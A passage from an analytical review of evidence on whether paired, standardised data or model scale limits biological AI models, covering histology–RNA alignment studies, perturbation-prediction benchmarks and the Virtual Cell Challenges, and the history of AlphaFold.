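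Gindra and colleagues suggest two explanations for the loss. The encoder may have learned batch effects in the RNA data, or it may have discarded image details that helped with prediction but not with matching. A third possibility is compression. In the mutation test, the aligned encoders described each patch with only 128 numbers, while the ordinary UNI uses 1,024. If the same was true in the gene activity test, some of the loss would be unrelated to RNA or batch effects.

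The extra round of contrastive training did the harm, so this result is not evidence against paired data as such. Both versions of each encoder relied on pairs, because the researchers used measured RNA to fit the final step that turns embeddings into gene activity.

Gindra and colleagues say their finding conflicts with earlier work, including *A visual–omics foundation model to bridge histopathology with spatial transcriptomics* (2025), which used 2.2 million pairs from 32 organs and reported consistently accurate results in a comparison with 22 other models. That is more than three times as many pairs as HESCAPE used, so contrastive training may need more data to be useful. But HESCAPE is a more direct test of contrastive training because it compares the same encoder before and after alignment, whereas models from different developers differ in many ways.

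### SPADE and the problem of easy matches

A model trained on many organs can do well at matching by learning to tell heart from skin. Redekop, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *SPADE*, which they trained on 515 human Visium samples from HEST-1k. They grouped similar-looking patches within each organ, then merged these groups into 16 larger ones that could span several organs. They trained a separate contrastive model on each of the 16, so the wrong answers in a batch looked much like the right one. For a new patch, SPADE combines the outputs of the 16 models, giving more weight to those trained on similar patches. This worked better than training one model on all the data.

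SPADE was tested on H&E slides alone, in eight tasks that involved classifying tumours and six that involved predicting survival or the return of prostate cancer. On classification, whether it beat UNI, a model trained only on images, depended on the method used to combine the patches of a slide. SPADE's average AUROC was 1.3 percentage points higher than UNI's with a method called ABMIL, but 0.7 points lower with one called TransMIL, where SPADE did worse on five of the eight tasks.

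The gains in predicting outcomes were larger and appeared with both methods. The score for these tasks was the C-index, the share of pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order (50% is chance). SPADE beat UNI by an average of 4.5 points with ABMIL and 5.8 with TransMIL. However, some of the test sets were very small. One of the biggest improvements was in predicting lung cancer survival, where the test set was a fifth of a dataset with 274 patients and 61 deaths, so it included only about 12 deaths.

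Redekop and colleagues did not train UNI any further, so SPADE's advantage over UNI could come from the RNA, from additional training on the HEST-1k images or from its use of 16 models. They also compared SPADE with TANGLE, which learned to match whole slides with bulk RNA, and concluded that spatial RNA is more useful than bulk RNA. But this comparison does not isolate the effect of spatial detail, because the two models trained on different patients and TANGLE produces a single embedding per slide, to which they fitted only a simple classifier.

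### Haiku: adding H&E images and text to protein maps

Cui, Leiby and colleagues (2026), in *Linking spatial biology and clinical histology via Haiku*, ran a better-controlled comparison. They first trained a protein encoder, using the VirTues design, on protein maps from 7,066 training sections. Of these, 3,218 sections from 1,606 patients also had a co-registered H&E image. To make Haiku, they used contrastive learning to align the encoder with the H&E images and with written descriptions of each patch. They compared Haiku with a VirTues model trained on the same protein maps.

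The table shows the results on two groups of patients who were not in either model's training data. Both models received only protein maps. The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good.

| Task | Patients | VirTues | Haiku | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer, survival (C-index) | 66 | 0.683 | 0.737 | 0.19 |
| Colorectal cancer, response to treatment (AUROC) | 66 | 0.721 | 0.730 | 0.75 |
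| Melanoma, response to immunotherapy (AUROC) | 75 | 0.352 | 0.756 | 0.01 |

Haiku had the higher average score each time, but chance could easily explain both colorectal results. The melanoma result is statistically significant, but VirTues scored only 0.352, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. It tended to rank patients in the wrong order, which makes Haiku's improvement look larger than it is. Haiku's score is still clearly better than guessing.

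Even if the gains are real, they may come from text rather than from pairing with H&E images, because the second stage of training added both. The text listed facts such as tumour type, treatment response and prognosis where known. A model that learned from other patients which protein patterns go with a good response could better predict response in new ones. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to train one version with only the H&E images added and another with only the text.

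The researchers also tested whether Haiku could find the protein map that belongs to an H&E patch among those from 336 new sections. The right map was in its top 50 for 61% of patches, so the model had learned a strong link between the two kinds of image. Estimates of the levels of 52 proteins, made from the maps it found, had an average correlation of 0.710 with the measured levels. Adding a description of the patient's disease to the search raised this only to 0.718. These correlations compare whole regions from different organs, so they partly reflect large differences, such as those between colon and lung. They are less informative about whether H&E can replace a protein measurement when comparing two colon cancers.

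Using both measurements on new tissue had a clearer benefit. Classifiers given both the H&E and protein embeddings identified tumour stage and grade better than those given only one. The F1 scores with both embeddings were very high for judgements based on a single patch, at 0.961 for tumour size and extent. All of a patient's patches have the same label, so if some were in the training set and others in the test set, a classifier could have predicted the label by recognising the patient.

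### M-Optimus and TARIO-2

Companies have some of the largest paired datasets, but outsiders can check less of their work. Bioptimus trained M-Optimus-1 on millions of H&E slides and on thousands of patient records that combine H&E, bulk RNA and spatial transcriptomics. All the spatial data came from one platform, Visium, but the company obtained its data through partnerships, and the samples came from several hospitals that used different staining and scanners.

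Bioptimus tested M-Optimus on 18 slides from seven types of cancer, measured with Xenium. M-Optimus predicted gene activity from H&E images 60% more accurately than DeepSpot, a public model. To separate the effect of its data from that of multimodal training, Bioptimus also tested its own image model, H-Optimus-1, fine-tuned on the same dataset as M-Optimus. Bioptimus attributes half of the gain over DeepSpot to its data and half to multimodal training.

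The part of the gain credited to data is H-Optimus's lead over DeepSpot. DeepSpot was trained on at most 36 slides from one or two kinds of cancer, so this part could come from more patients, more types of tissue or better measurements. The other part is M-Optimus's lead over H-Optimus. Both models were trained on the same pairs, so this lead shows the value of a training method, not of paired data. On new patients from the company's own collection, the lead was 12% when M-Optimus received only the H&E image and 16% when it also received bulk RNA.

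On the public benchmark that accompanies HEST-1k, M-Optimus had an average correlation of 0.440, compared with 0.423 for H-Optimus. Image models did worse on this kind of task after alignment in HESCAPE, but this small improvement shows that adding RNA to the training of an image model does not always damage it. Adding RNA made almost no difference on ordinary pathology tasks, such as detecting mutations and metastases, where the average AUROC was 0.664 with it and 0.661 without.

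Two of the company's other experiments are evidence against the need for strictly uniform data. A model trained on data from five clinical sites did at least as well at every site as a model trained on that site alone. A model trained on all types of cancer beat the specialised models on every type except glioblastoma, a brain cancer. But the pooled models also had more training data. A fair test would have given the site-specific and pooled models the same number of samples.

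Bioptimus also trained on increasing shares of its data, doubling from 5% to 80%. Performance was still improving at 80%, unlike in many of the experiments with RNA from separate cells. The company concludes that paired data, not model design, is the bottleneck. The experiment supports collecting more paired samples, even of the existing kind. To show that they are a better investment than compute, Bioptimus would also have to vary the compute and compare the costs.

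Anyone with access to M-Optimus could repeat the HEST test, because the benchmark is public. Bioptimus gives access to the model on request, but its training data and main test sets are proprietary.

Noetik's TARIO-2 is closer to what supporters of standardised data want, because the company makes its own measurements and spreads tumours across shared slides to reduce confounding. R&D World reports two tests on patients whose outcomes were already known. In the first, the model ranked 49 patients by how likely they were to respond to treatment. Of the top 30%, 64% had responded, compared with 9% of the rest (consistent with 9 of 14 patients and 3 of 35). In the second, which had 47 patients, those it ranked highest had a hazard ratio of 0.18, meaning their risk of dying at any given time was about a fifth of the other patients' risk.

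These are large differences, but they come from fewer than 100 patients. The test was retrospective, so it also matters whether the researchers chose the 30% cut-off before they saw the outcomes. The results show only that the model's rankings were informative. Measuring how much Noetik's uniform production contributed would require a second model of the same design, trained on the same number of tumours from many laboratories.

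### Comparing paired and unpaired data directly

None of the results above compares the same model trained on equal amounts of paired and unpaired data, or of uniform and pooled data. Researchers could use existing collections to test the value of pairing. They could train several versions of a model on the same 1,000 paired sections, using the same compute, but withhold the matches between images and RNA maps for a different share of the sections in each version. The scores on new donors would then show how many pairs the model needs. The model would also have to learn from unpaired samples, for example by reconstructing hidden parts of each modality, because ordinary contrastive learning works only with pairs.

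Methods that measure several modalities in the same single cell avoid the alignment problem. CITE-seq measures RNA and surface proteins, while TEA-seq and DOGMA-seq also measure open chromatin. Song and colleagues trained scAnyOmics on 690,880 blood cells from six studies that used such methods. They tested how much measuring a second modality in a new cell improves predictions of a third, but they did not train a version on unpaired cells.

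| Target | Input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins | RNA | 0.25 |
| Proteins | RNA and chromatin | 0.28 |
| RNA | Proteins | 0.29 |
| RNA | Proteins and chromatin | 0.31 |
| Chromatin | RNA | 0.56 |
| Chromatin | RNA and proteins | 0.53 |

The scores for proteins and RNA are median correlations, and those for chromatin are AUROCs. Adding a second modality raised the correlations by only 0.02 or 0.03 and made the chromatin predictions slightly worse. The RNA and protein predictions gained more from the embeddings of UCE, the RNA model mentioned in the theory section. Knowledge from a large unpaired dataset therefore helped the multi-modal model more than an extra measurement of each new cell. Paired data were still needed, because the model learned how the modalities relate from cells in which they had been measured together.

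Many of the pairs had also been lost before training. In the largest of the six studies, 14 of the 19 sets of cells had no usable chromatin data because the barcodes that identify each cell in the chromatin files did not match those in the RNA files. This affected about 300,000 cells. The whole collection had 309,724 cells with all three measurements, and consistent records might have nearly doubled that number without any new experiments, which are the expensive part of the work.

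## Benchmarks that set large models against simple predictors

If cell models were limited only by compute and the number of cells they train on, the largest ones should easily beat rules simple enough to apply with a pocket calculator. Researchers have tested this mainly by having models predict how a cell responds to a perturbation, which is what virtual cells are meant to do. Until late 2026, the large models usually matched the simple rules or did worse.

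### The task and its simple rivals

Most of the data come from Perturb-seq, in which researchers switch genes off or on in a large pool of cells and then sequence each cell's RNA. They average the cells that received the same change to get one RNA profile per perturbation, which they compare with the profile of untreated control cells. A model is trained on some of the perturbations and has to predict the effects of others. These may involve a gene not perturbed in the training data, two genes perturbed together, or a perturbation from the training data applied to a new type of cell.

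Suppose a gene's expression level in control cells is 5.0 on a base-2 logarithmic scale. Its level is 6.0 when researchers activate gene A, 5.5 when they activate gene B, and 5.2 on average across all the perturbations in the training data. Three simple rules predict its level when A and B are both activated.

| Rule | Calculation | Prediction | Error if the measured level is 6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
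| No change | Level in control cells | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Average response | Mean over the training perturbations | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| Additive | 6.0 + 5.5 − 5.0 | 6.5 | 0.3 |

On this scale, activating A doubles the gene's RNA and activating B raises it by 41%, so the additive rule predicts 2.8 times the control amount. The measured amount is 2.3 times the control. Biologists call such a departure from the sum a genetic interaction, and the additive rule cannot predict one. This interaction is buffering because the joint effect is smaller than the sum. If the joint effect were larger than the sum, the interaction would be synergistic.

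Developers had not always tested their models against whichever of these rules was hardest to beat. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* introduced a widely used neural network. For genes that were not perturbed in training, the paper compares the network with a prediction of no change, a linear gene network and an older model called CPA, but not with the average response.

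### Seven models against the sum and the average

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) along with GEARS and CPA. They used data on K562 leukaemia cells in which another team had activated 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. They fine-tuned the models on all the single activations and half the pairs, tested them on the other 62 pairs, and repeated this with five random splits. The error was the distance between the predicted and measured levels of the 1,000 most active genes.

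Every model had a substantially larger error than the additive rule, which uses no data on pairs. The models were also no better than the no-change rule at finding interactions, which made up about 4% of the measurements. The no-change rule can find some of them because, when two genes have strong effects in the same direction, predicting no change amounts to predicting extreme buffering. The models also predicted mostly buffering. They rarely predicted synergy, and those predictions were rarely correct. Three of the models (scBERT, scGPT and UCE) gave most genes the same predicted level whichever perturbation they were asked about.

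The next test used single genes that were not perturbed in the training data. Here the rivals were the average response and a linear model,

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Y holds the measured levels, b is the average response, G describes each measured gene with a few numbers, and P does the same for each perturbed gene. Fitting the model means finding the matrix W that best links the two descriptions. No deep-learning model consistently beat either simple predictor.

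Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also used the linear model to find out which part of a large model was useful, by replacing G or P with numbers taken from elsewhere. With gene embeddings from scGPT or scFoundation, the linear model beat the average response but did not consistently beat the version that used only the training data. The version that took P from perturbation experiments in another dataset, usually on a different cell line, consistently beat everything else. Pretraining on perturbations therefore clearly helped, while pretraining on atlases of unperturbed cells helped only slightly.

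The study covered four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, and limited fine-tuning to three days. The researchers asked the models' developers to check their code, which makes simple mistakes less likely. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) reached a similar result in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, where a simple method from the drug company Pfizer outperformed the best deep-learning models.

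### The dispute over metrics

According to Saram Consulting's *Representation Is Solved, Simulation Isn't* (2026), critics replied that the metrics were miscalibrated. A well-calibrated metric gives a low score to a prediction that contains nothing specific to the perturbation, and a high score to a repeat of the experiment. Common metrics don't always do this.

Suppose a perturbation raises the expression of 20 of 1,000 genes by 1 unit and leaves the rest unchanged. A model predicts all 20 correctly but is off by 0.2 on each of the other 980, so its total squared error is 980 × 0.2² = 39.2. A rule that always predicts no change has a total squared error of 20 × 1² = 20. The rule scores better even though it misses every gene that responded, but a biologist who wants to know which genes respond would prefer the model.

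Correlation can also be high for a prediction that is the same for every perturbation. Suppose every perturbation stresses the cells, raising the same 50 genes, and also raises 5 genes of its own, all by 1 unit each. A prediction that contains only the 50 stress genes has a correlation of 0.95 with the true response. *Systema*, a framework for evaluating such predictions, calls these shared effects systematic variation. On ten datasets, average responses performed about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT.

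These flaws do not fully explain the earlier results. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also scored the double activations using only the genes that changed most, and using the correlation between predicted and measured changes. The overall result was the same. Removing shared effects from a metric also lowers the score of any model that has learned little beyond them, so it does not automatically favour large models.

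Some large models do better on other measures. *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction* (Cole, Huizing and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier studies contradicted one another, but concludes that foundation models do improve these predictions. Its authors work for GenBio AI, a company that develops foundation models. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites several benchmarks with metrics on which foundation models win, and its authors "feel the jury is still out".

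### State and the first Virtual Cell Challenge

Arc Institute released its State model in June 2025 and described it in the journal *Cell* in 2026. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Arc Institute Virtual Cell AI* (2026), one part of the model learned to represent cells from data on 167 million unperturbed cells, and a second part learned from more than 100 million perturbed cells how a gene knockout or a drug shifts that representation. The second part works on sets of cells because nobody can sequence the same cell before and after a perturbation.

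Arc Institute reports that State beats all published methods and generalises to kinds of cell for which it had no perturbation data in training. But when Arc announced its next model, Stack, it still listed prediction in entirely new contexts, without perturbation data from them, as one of the most fundamental unsolved challenges. The 100 million perturbed cells came from only 70 cell lines, or about 1.4 million per line.

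Arc also runs an annual competition, the Virtual Cell Challenge. For the first, in 2025, it turned down 300 genes one at a time in H1 human embryonic stem cells and measured about 300,000 cells. According to BiopharmaTrend, it gave entrants the results for 150 genes to train on, used 50 for a public leaderboard and kept 100 for the final test. The data were unusually good, with over 50,000 UMIs per cell and about 1,000 cells per perturbation.

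Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes three metrics:

- whether a model identified the genes that responded
- whether its prediction for one perturbation was closer to the measured result for that perturbation than to the results for others
- the mean absolute error across all genes

Almost every model did worse than the average-response baseline on absolute error. The rules did not penalise entrants for falling below the baseline, so the best teams ignored this metric and concentrated on the other two. Teams could then raise their scores by exaggerating their predictions.

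Suppose perturbation A changes two genes by +3 and +3, and perturbation B changes them by +0.5 and −0.5. A model predicts +1 and +1 for A, which is in the right direction but too small. This prediction is 2 + 2 = 4 away from the true result for A but only 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 away from the result for B, so the model appears to have confused A with B. Multiplying the prediction by ten gives +10 and +10, which is 14 away from A and 20 away from B. The prediction now scores as correct on the metric, although its absolute error has more than tripled.

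*Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, by gmdbioinformatics, reports that transformations of random data sometimes scored higher than the top models. Arc responded with an extra prize based on seven metrics, and Altos Labs won it with a model pretrained on about 7 million cells.

The main prize results also give little support for relying on scale alone. The winners, from BioMap Research, combined a pretrained model with simple statistics, such as how often each gene responds to perturbations. They told Arc that "purely AI-based approaches did not consistently outperform statistical baselines". The third-place team used a statistical method that combined average responses from several cell lines. A Saez Lab team came 14th with a model that trained in minutes, according to pablormier's *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge*.

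Arc found that adding protein embeddings helped several top teams. The embeddings came from models of protein sequences and contained no measurements of proteins in the perturbed cells, so this finding is not evidence that paired measurements help.

### The 2026 challenge

The second challenge was harder. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes a zero-shot test on six cell lines, three for the leaderboard and three for the final ranking. Entrants received profiles of unperturbed cells and a list of genes to turn down, but no perturbation results from those lines. They could train on any other data. Arc ranked entrants on six metrics to make any single metric harder to exploit.

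Arc announced the results in November. The table gives the top three teams, as described in DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026).

| Team | Score | Perturbation data | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illumina | 0.4399 | The company's Billion Cell Atlas, with more than 200 cell lines | Statistical transfer that gives more weight to the most relevant experiments |
| FlowState | 0.3348 | 222 public datasets from 128 studies and 86 cell contexts | Separate modules for the direction, size and cell-to-cell spread of a response |
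| X-team (Xaira) | 0.3263 | In-house and external screens with over 37 million cells | Foundation model combined with existing experiments |

All the leading teams whose methods are known started from measured responses in other cells and adjusted them to the new cell line. They could do this because public screens already covered nearly all of the 300 test genes, with 277 in K562 data and 298 in data from two other lines. Even Xaira, whose X-Cell model has billions of parameters, did not submit the model's predictions on their own.

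Illumina's lead of 0.105 was about five times the gap between second and seventh place. Illumina (2026), which sells sequencing machines, attributes this lead to the atlas. The atlas contains far more perturbation data than most competitors had, and with 200 lines it is more likely to include some that resemble the test lines. But Illumina also used its own statistical methods, and nobody has run those methods on FlowState's data.

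FlowState was a team of two independent researchers with no laboratory and no pretrained model. They spent much of their effort making results from different laboratories comparable. A team from the Korean company AgingLab, which also used only public data, came sixth of 805. Harmonised data from many laboratories were therefore enough to beat a foundation model backed by a company's own screens, but not to match the atlas.

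Arc's analysis of ten leading models found that they all overestimated how similarly different cell lines respond when researchers turn down the same gene. The measured responses have a similarity of 0.55, but the models predicted 0.77 to 0.89. They had learned what the lines have in common but too little about how they differ. Arc's adviser David Burke said that the models do not yet add much to a measurement from another cell line.

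They also predicted too many responding genes. A typical perturbation significantly changed 22 to 44 genes in the leaderboard data, while Illumina's model predicted a median of about 500. Scores were lowest for U-87MG, a brain cancer line in which a typical perturbation changed 102 genes.

### A large model that beats the average

Google DeepMind's CellGemma, released on 1 December 2026, is the strongest evidence so far for large models. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues trained it on more than 564 million cell profiles and fine-tuned it on 15,905 perturbations in 235 cell lines (*Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, 2026). The model predicts how each response differs from the average, so it is not rewarded for relearning what all perturbations share.

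CellGemma was tested in 32 settings against eight other methods, including State. Repeated experiments do not agree perfectly, so the overall scores are expressed as a share of the achievable signal. CellGemma recovered 49%, compared with 33% for the average response and 31% for the best earlier model that covers a broad range of perturbations. The table shows correlations between predicted and measured responses for some of the settings.

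| Test | Average response | CellGemma |
|---|---|---|
| New drug (Tahoe data) | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| New gene, K562 cells | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| New gene, RPE1 cells | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| New gene, 2025 challenge data | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| New pair of genes, each seen in training | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The gain was large for new drugs and modest for new genes. For pairs, Wang and colleagues did not include the additive rule, which would have been a stronger baseline than the average response.

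The result matters for the claim because CellGemma learned from RNA data produced by many different studies, so existing data contained useful information that earlier models had failed to extract. CellGemma differed from those models in its size, its broader perturbation data and its focus on departures from the average, so the experiment does not show which of these explains its success.

### Recognising cell types and tissue regions

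Simple methods also do well at classifying cells. In *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks*, Souza and Mehta (2026) ranked the genes within each cell by activity and applied standard linear methods to the ranks. For comparison, they gave embeddings from TranscriptFormer, UCE and other pretrained models to the same kind of classifier. With far less compute, the simple pipelines matched or nearly matched the best results in identifying cell types, detecting COVID-19 infection and transferring cell labels between species, and they often beat the foundation models.

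Souza and Mehta conclude that current tests mostly reward structure that is already easy to find in RNA counts. They did not try fine-tuning, and large models might do better with it or on harder tests. For human cell types, Souza and Mehta split cells at random within each tissue, so one donor's cells could be in both the training and test sets.

*A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 foundation models on more than 50 datasets. Most of the models did not separate batch effects from biological differences well when used zero-shot, which Kedzierska and colleagues had also found. Principal component analysis (PCA) came second overall at grouping cells by type.

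None of the models, which were trained on ordinary single-cell RNA data, beat PCA on spatial data. On brain sections measured with Visium, PCA had an adjusted Rand index of 0.19 and the best foundation model had 0.18, both very poor scores. In one breast cancer sample, only PCA separated invasive cancer from cancer that had not yet spread into the surrounding tissue.

Pretraining helped when labels were very scarce. Hou and colleagues picked five cell types at a time and gave each method one labelled cell per type. A classifier that used raw gene levels was right 54% of the time, and five of the foundation models consistently beat it. With five labelled cells per type, the same classifier reached 88% and matched the best models on one liver dataset.

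On spatial data too, most of the models beat the raw gene levels once they had five labelled examples of each region in kidney and lung tumours. Their embeddings must already have contained useful information about the regions that the zero-shot test had not revealed. The models therefore improved on this task without the new spatial training data one might have expected them to need.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single‐Cell Data Analysis*, found no statistically significant correlation between performance and the amount of pretraining data, the number of tissues or the number of parameters. This gives limited support to the plateau that DenAdel and colleagues found, because half of the correlations were based on only four models. With four models, even a perfect match between two rankings has an exact two-sided P value of 0.083, so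 those tests could hardly have found a link.

### Four explanations for the weak results

Large models may do badly at predicting the effects of perturbations because of faulty scoring, noisy data, unsuitable designs or too few perturbation experiments. Existing results partly separate these causes.

Faulty scoring certainly distorted the 2025 leaderboard, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The models in the 2026 challenge predicted responses that were much too similar across cell lines, which is visible without any ranking formula. Scoring is also still not fixed, since the 2026 winner predicted more than ten times as many responding genes as there were.

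Noise lowers every method's score, but it can hurt a flexible model more than a predictor that uses a simple average, because random errors largely cancel in an average. Differences in the number of cells measured per perturbation make this worse. If a gene's level varies between cells with a standard deviation of 1, the average of 25 cells has a typical error of 0.2, compared with 0.05 for 400 cells. A perturbation measured in few cells will therefore seem to have larger effects than it does. Turbine's *Correcting Cell Count Bias Improves Perturbation Effect Estimates and Virtual Cell Models* (2026) reports that correcting for this improved the company's models without new experiments.

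Comparing a model with repeated experiments shows how much it could improve before noise in the test data limits it. CellGemma missed about half of the achievable signal. Noise in the test data cannot explain that shortfall, but noise in the training data still could.

Unsuitable designs were part of the problem. When Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues gave a linear model the embeddings learned by scGPT and GEARS, it predicted as well as the original networks or better, so the networks' final steps were adding nothing useful. In their one comparison of model sizes, versions of UCE with four and 33 layers performed equally well.

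**A shortage of perturbation experiments** is the explanation with the most direct support. In the linear model, pretraining on other perturbations helped much more than pretraining on large atlases. The models' failure to capture differences between cell lines also suggests that the training data lacked variety, since even State's huge training set covered only 70 lines. Illumina's win is consistent with this explanation but less conclusive.

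### Why failure does not identify the remedy

A model trained on 100 million cells can predict less accurately than a simple average for several reasons, just as a scaling experiment can plateau for several reasons. Paired or uniform data might help, but so might ordinary RNA measurements from more cell lines, or a better model.

The results so far fit these alternatives at least as well. Pretraining on a K562 screen also improved predictions for K562 data from a separate study, so the improvement did not require both datasets to come from one production run. FlowState came second with data from 128 studies. CellGemma beat the average response without paired measurements. Uniform production may explain some of the success of Illumina's atlas, but the atlas is also larger and more varied than most rivals' data. It records RNA rather than paired measurements, so its success is not evidence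 for pairing.

To test uniformity directly, researchers could train one model on part of a uniformly produced atlas and another on public screens with the same number of cells, genes and cell lines. To test pairing, they could measure RNA and proteins in the same perturbed cells and train the model with and without the protein data. A third version, which replaces the protein data with RNA from additional perturbations that cost the same to measure, would show whether pairing was the better use of the money.

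## The history of protein structure prediction as a test case

Supporters of standardised data often cite protein structure prediction, where AI has already succeeded. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and for decades researchers tried to predict the shape from the order of the amino acids. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did this with near-experimental accuracy for most of the proteins in a blind test. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on the National Academies report, argues that such a model first needs comprehensive, well-curated data, which few areas of biology have. The history of protein structure prediction supports only part of this argument.

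### The archive and the contest

The structures came from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive that opened in 1971. Determining a structure can take months or years of laboratory work. Most journals require researchers to deposit the atoms' coordinates in the archive, in a common format, before a structure is published. Software then checks each entry for problems such as overlapping atoms or a poor fit to the raw measurements.

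The commentary gives the usual figure of about 200,000 structures, but the archive did not reach that size until 2023. DeepMind's announcement, *Developing an AI solution to 50-year-old protein challenge* (2020), gives about 170,000. Many entries in the archive are near-copies of others. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, who rebuilt and retrained AlphaFold 2 in *OpenFold* (2024), say the original was trained on about 132,000 structures.

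The PDB's data are harmonised but not standardised in the strict sense, because thousands of laboratories made them with their own protocols, by firing X-rays at protein crystals, imaging frozen molecules or using magnetic resonance. Jumper, Evans and colleagues write in the AlphaFold 2 paper, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), that the model had to cope with missing information about the conditions behind each structure. Policy papers often use "standardisation" in the looser sense of harmonisation. Staff of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology write in *Driving AIxBio Innovation Through Data and Standardization* (2024) that standardisation should ideally let researchers combine datasets regardless of how each was made. The PDB is a strong argument for open deposits, a common format and error checks, but not for putting every sample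 through one protocol.

The history of protein structure prediction is evidence for the value of paired data. Every entry in the Protein Data Bank links a sequence to a structure, and AlphaFold 2 learned from these pairs to predict structure from sequence.

The field also had an agreed test, CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). Every two years since 1994, its organisers have given teams the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, and assessors have compared the predictions with the laboratory results. According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, accuracy improved slowly from the mid-1990s until 2016, and methods still could not predict difficult proteins accurately. The contest's main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of the chain is close to its true position. MobiHealthNews' *DeepMind AI's protein folding prediction achieves unprecedented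 accuracy* gives just under 60 for the first AlphaFold in 2018 and a median of 92.4 for AlphaFold 2 in 2020, although the 2018 figure covers only the hardest proteins.

### Sequences without structures

For every structure in the archive, public databases hold more than 10,000 protein sequences without a measured structure. AlphaFold 2 searches these sequences for relatives of the protein and lines them up in a multiple sequence alignment. Suppose positions 20 and 75 touch in the folded protein. A mutation that makes the amino acid at position 20 bulkier may spoil the fit unless the one at position 75 shrinks, so the two positions tend to change together across species. These paired changes in the alignment are evidence that the positions are close.

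One of the databases, BFD, covers 2.2 billion sequences. Many are metagenomic, from DNA extracted directly from soil, seawater and other environments. Jumper and colleagues repeated the predictions for the contest proteins with fewer databases. Removing BFD lowered accuracy by 0.4 GDT points and removing MGnify, another metagenomic collection, lowered it by 0.7, but removing both lowered it by 6.1. Scores for most proteins hardly changed, while a few fell by more than 20 points. Accuracy drops substantially when a protein has fewer than about 30 known relatives, and having more than about 100 adds little.

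DeepMind also used unlabelled sequences to make extra training data. A first version of the model predicted structures for 355,993 sequences. The final version drew three-quarters of its training examples from these predictions and the rest from real structures. This improved accuracy considerably and took more compute but no laboratory work.

The total compute was still small. Training AlphaFold 2 took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips, which at full speed could have carried out about 7 × 10²¹ operations. OpenAI's GPT-3, a leading language model from the same year, needed about 3 × 10²³, or over 40 times as many. The AlphaFold 2 figure covers one run, but DeepMind trained five final models as well as the one that labelled the sequences. Six such runs would have used about a seventh of GPT-3's compute, not counting experiments during development.

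### Why the structures were not enough

All the teams in the 2020 contest could use the same public structures. AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre), compared with 2.8 Å for the next best team. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. Access to structures cannot explain this gap, so it must come from the model's design, how DeepMind trained it and perhaps a larger computing budget.

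AlphaFold 2 keeps a record of how each pair of amino acids is related and updates it using a third amino acid. If A is 5 Å from B, and B is 5 Å from C, then A and C cannot be more than 10 Å apart. Updates like this help the model reach a geometrically consistent shape, and Jumper and colleagues say the design lets it learn far more efficiently from limited data. They also removed components one at a time. *Starting at Go* notes that many different mechanisms contributed and that their effects largely added up.

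AlphaFold 2 trained on more structures than its predecessor. According to *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Antibodies*, the first AlphaFold used 29,427 after its developers filtered out similar ones. But Ahdritz and colleagues found that the newer design needed far fewer. They scored predictions by lDDT, a 0-to-1 measure of how well the predicted distances between nearby parts of a protein match the real ones. With the full training set, the model peaked at 0.83. With 10,000 randomly chosen protein chains, it passed 0.81 after about a third as many training steps. With 1,000 chains, it reached 0.64, slightly above the first AlphaFold's median of 0.62 in the 2018 contest.

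That last comparison is loose because the test proteins differed. The small models also failed to learn some rarer structural details, and every version still had alignments from the full sequence databases. Even so, the archive held 10,000 entries by about 2000, two decades before AlphaFold 2. The design, most of the sequences and fast enough chips were among the things still missing. By 2020, structures were no longer the bottleneck, since a further 120,000, each of which took months of work, had raised the score only slightly.

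The variety of protein chains in the training data mattered more than their number. A model trained on about 6,400 chains from a tenth of the known fold types did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains from all the known types. Yet models trained almost entirely on helices, or almost entirely on flat sheets, still scored above 0.7 on proteins containing both.

### Where the archive is thin

A protein forms crystals only if its copies have nearly the same shape, so the PDB contains too few flexible proteins and membrane proteins. It also had only 1,664 RNA structures when Ahdritz and colleagues counted. Jumper and colleagues found AlphaFold 2 much less accurate for proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with other proteins.

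Some proteins switch between two folds in response to signals in the cell. AlphaFold 2 sometimes predicts both, but *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* reports that OpenFold's training data contained both folds of every protein studied. Schafer and Porter (2024), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*, tested eight fold-switching proteins with a version of the network trained on fewer structures. They conclude that the original model's successes depend on the correct structures having been in its training data.

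Antibodies are also difficult because they mutate so fast that alignments provide little information about them, as Latent Space's *ESM* explains. ESMFold2, a newer model from Biohub, predicts structures without an alignment. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* reports that ESMFold2 predicted 50% of antibody–target complexes acceptably, compared with 47% for AlphaFold 3, so both models still fail on about half of them.

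### Larger protein language models

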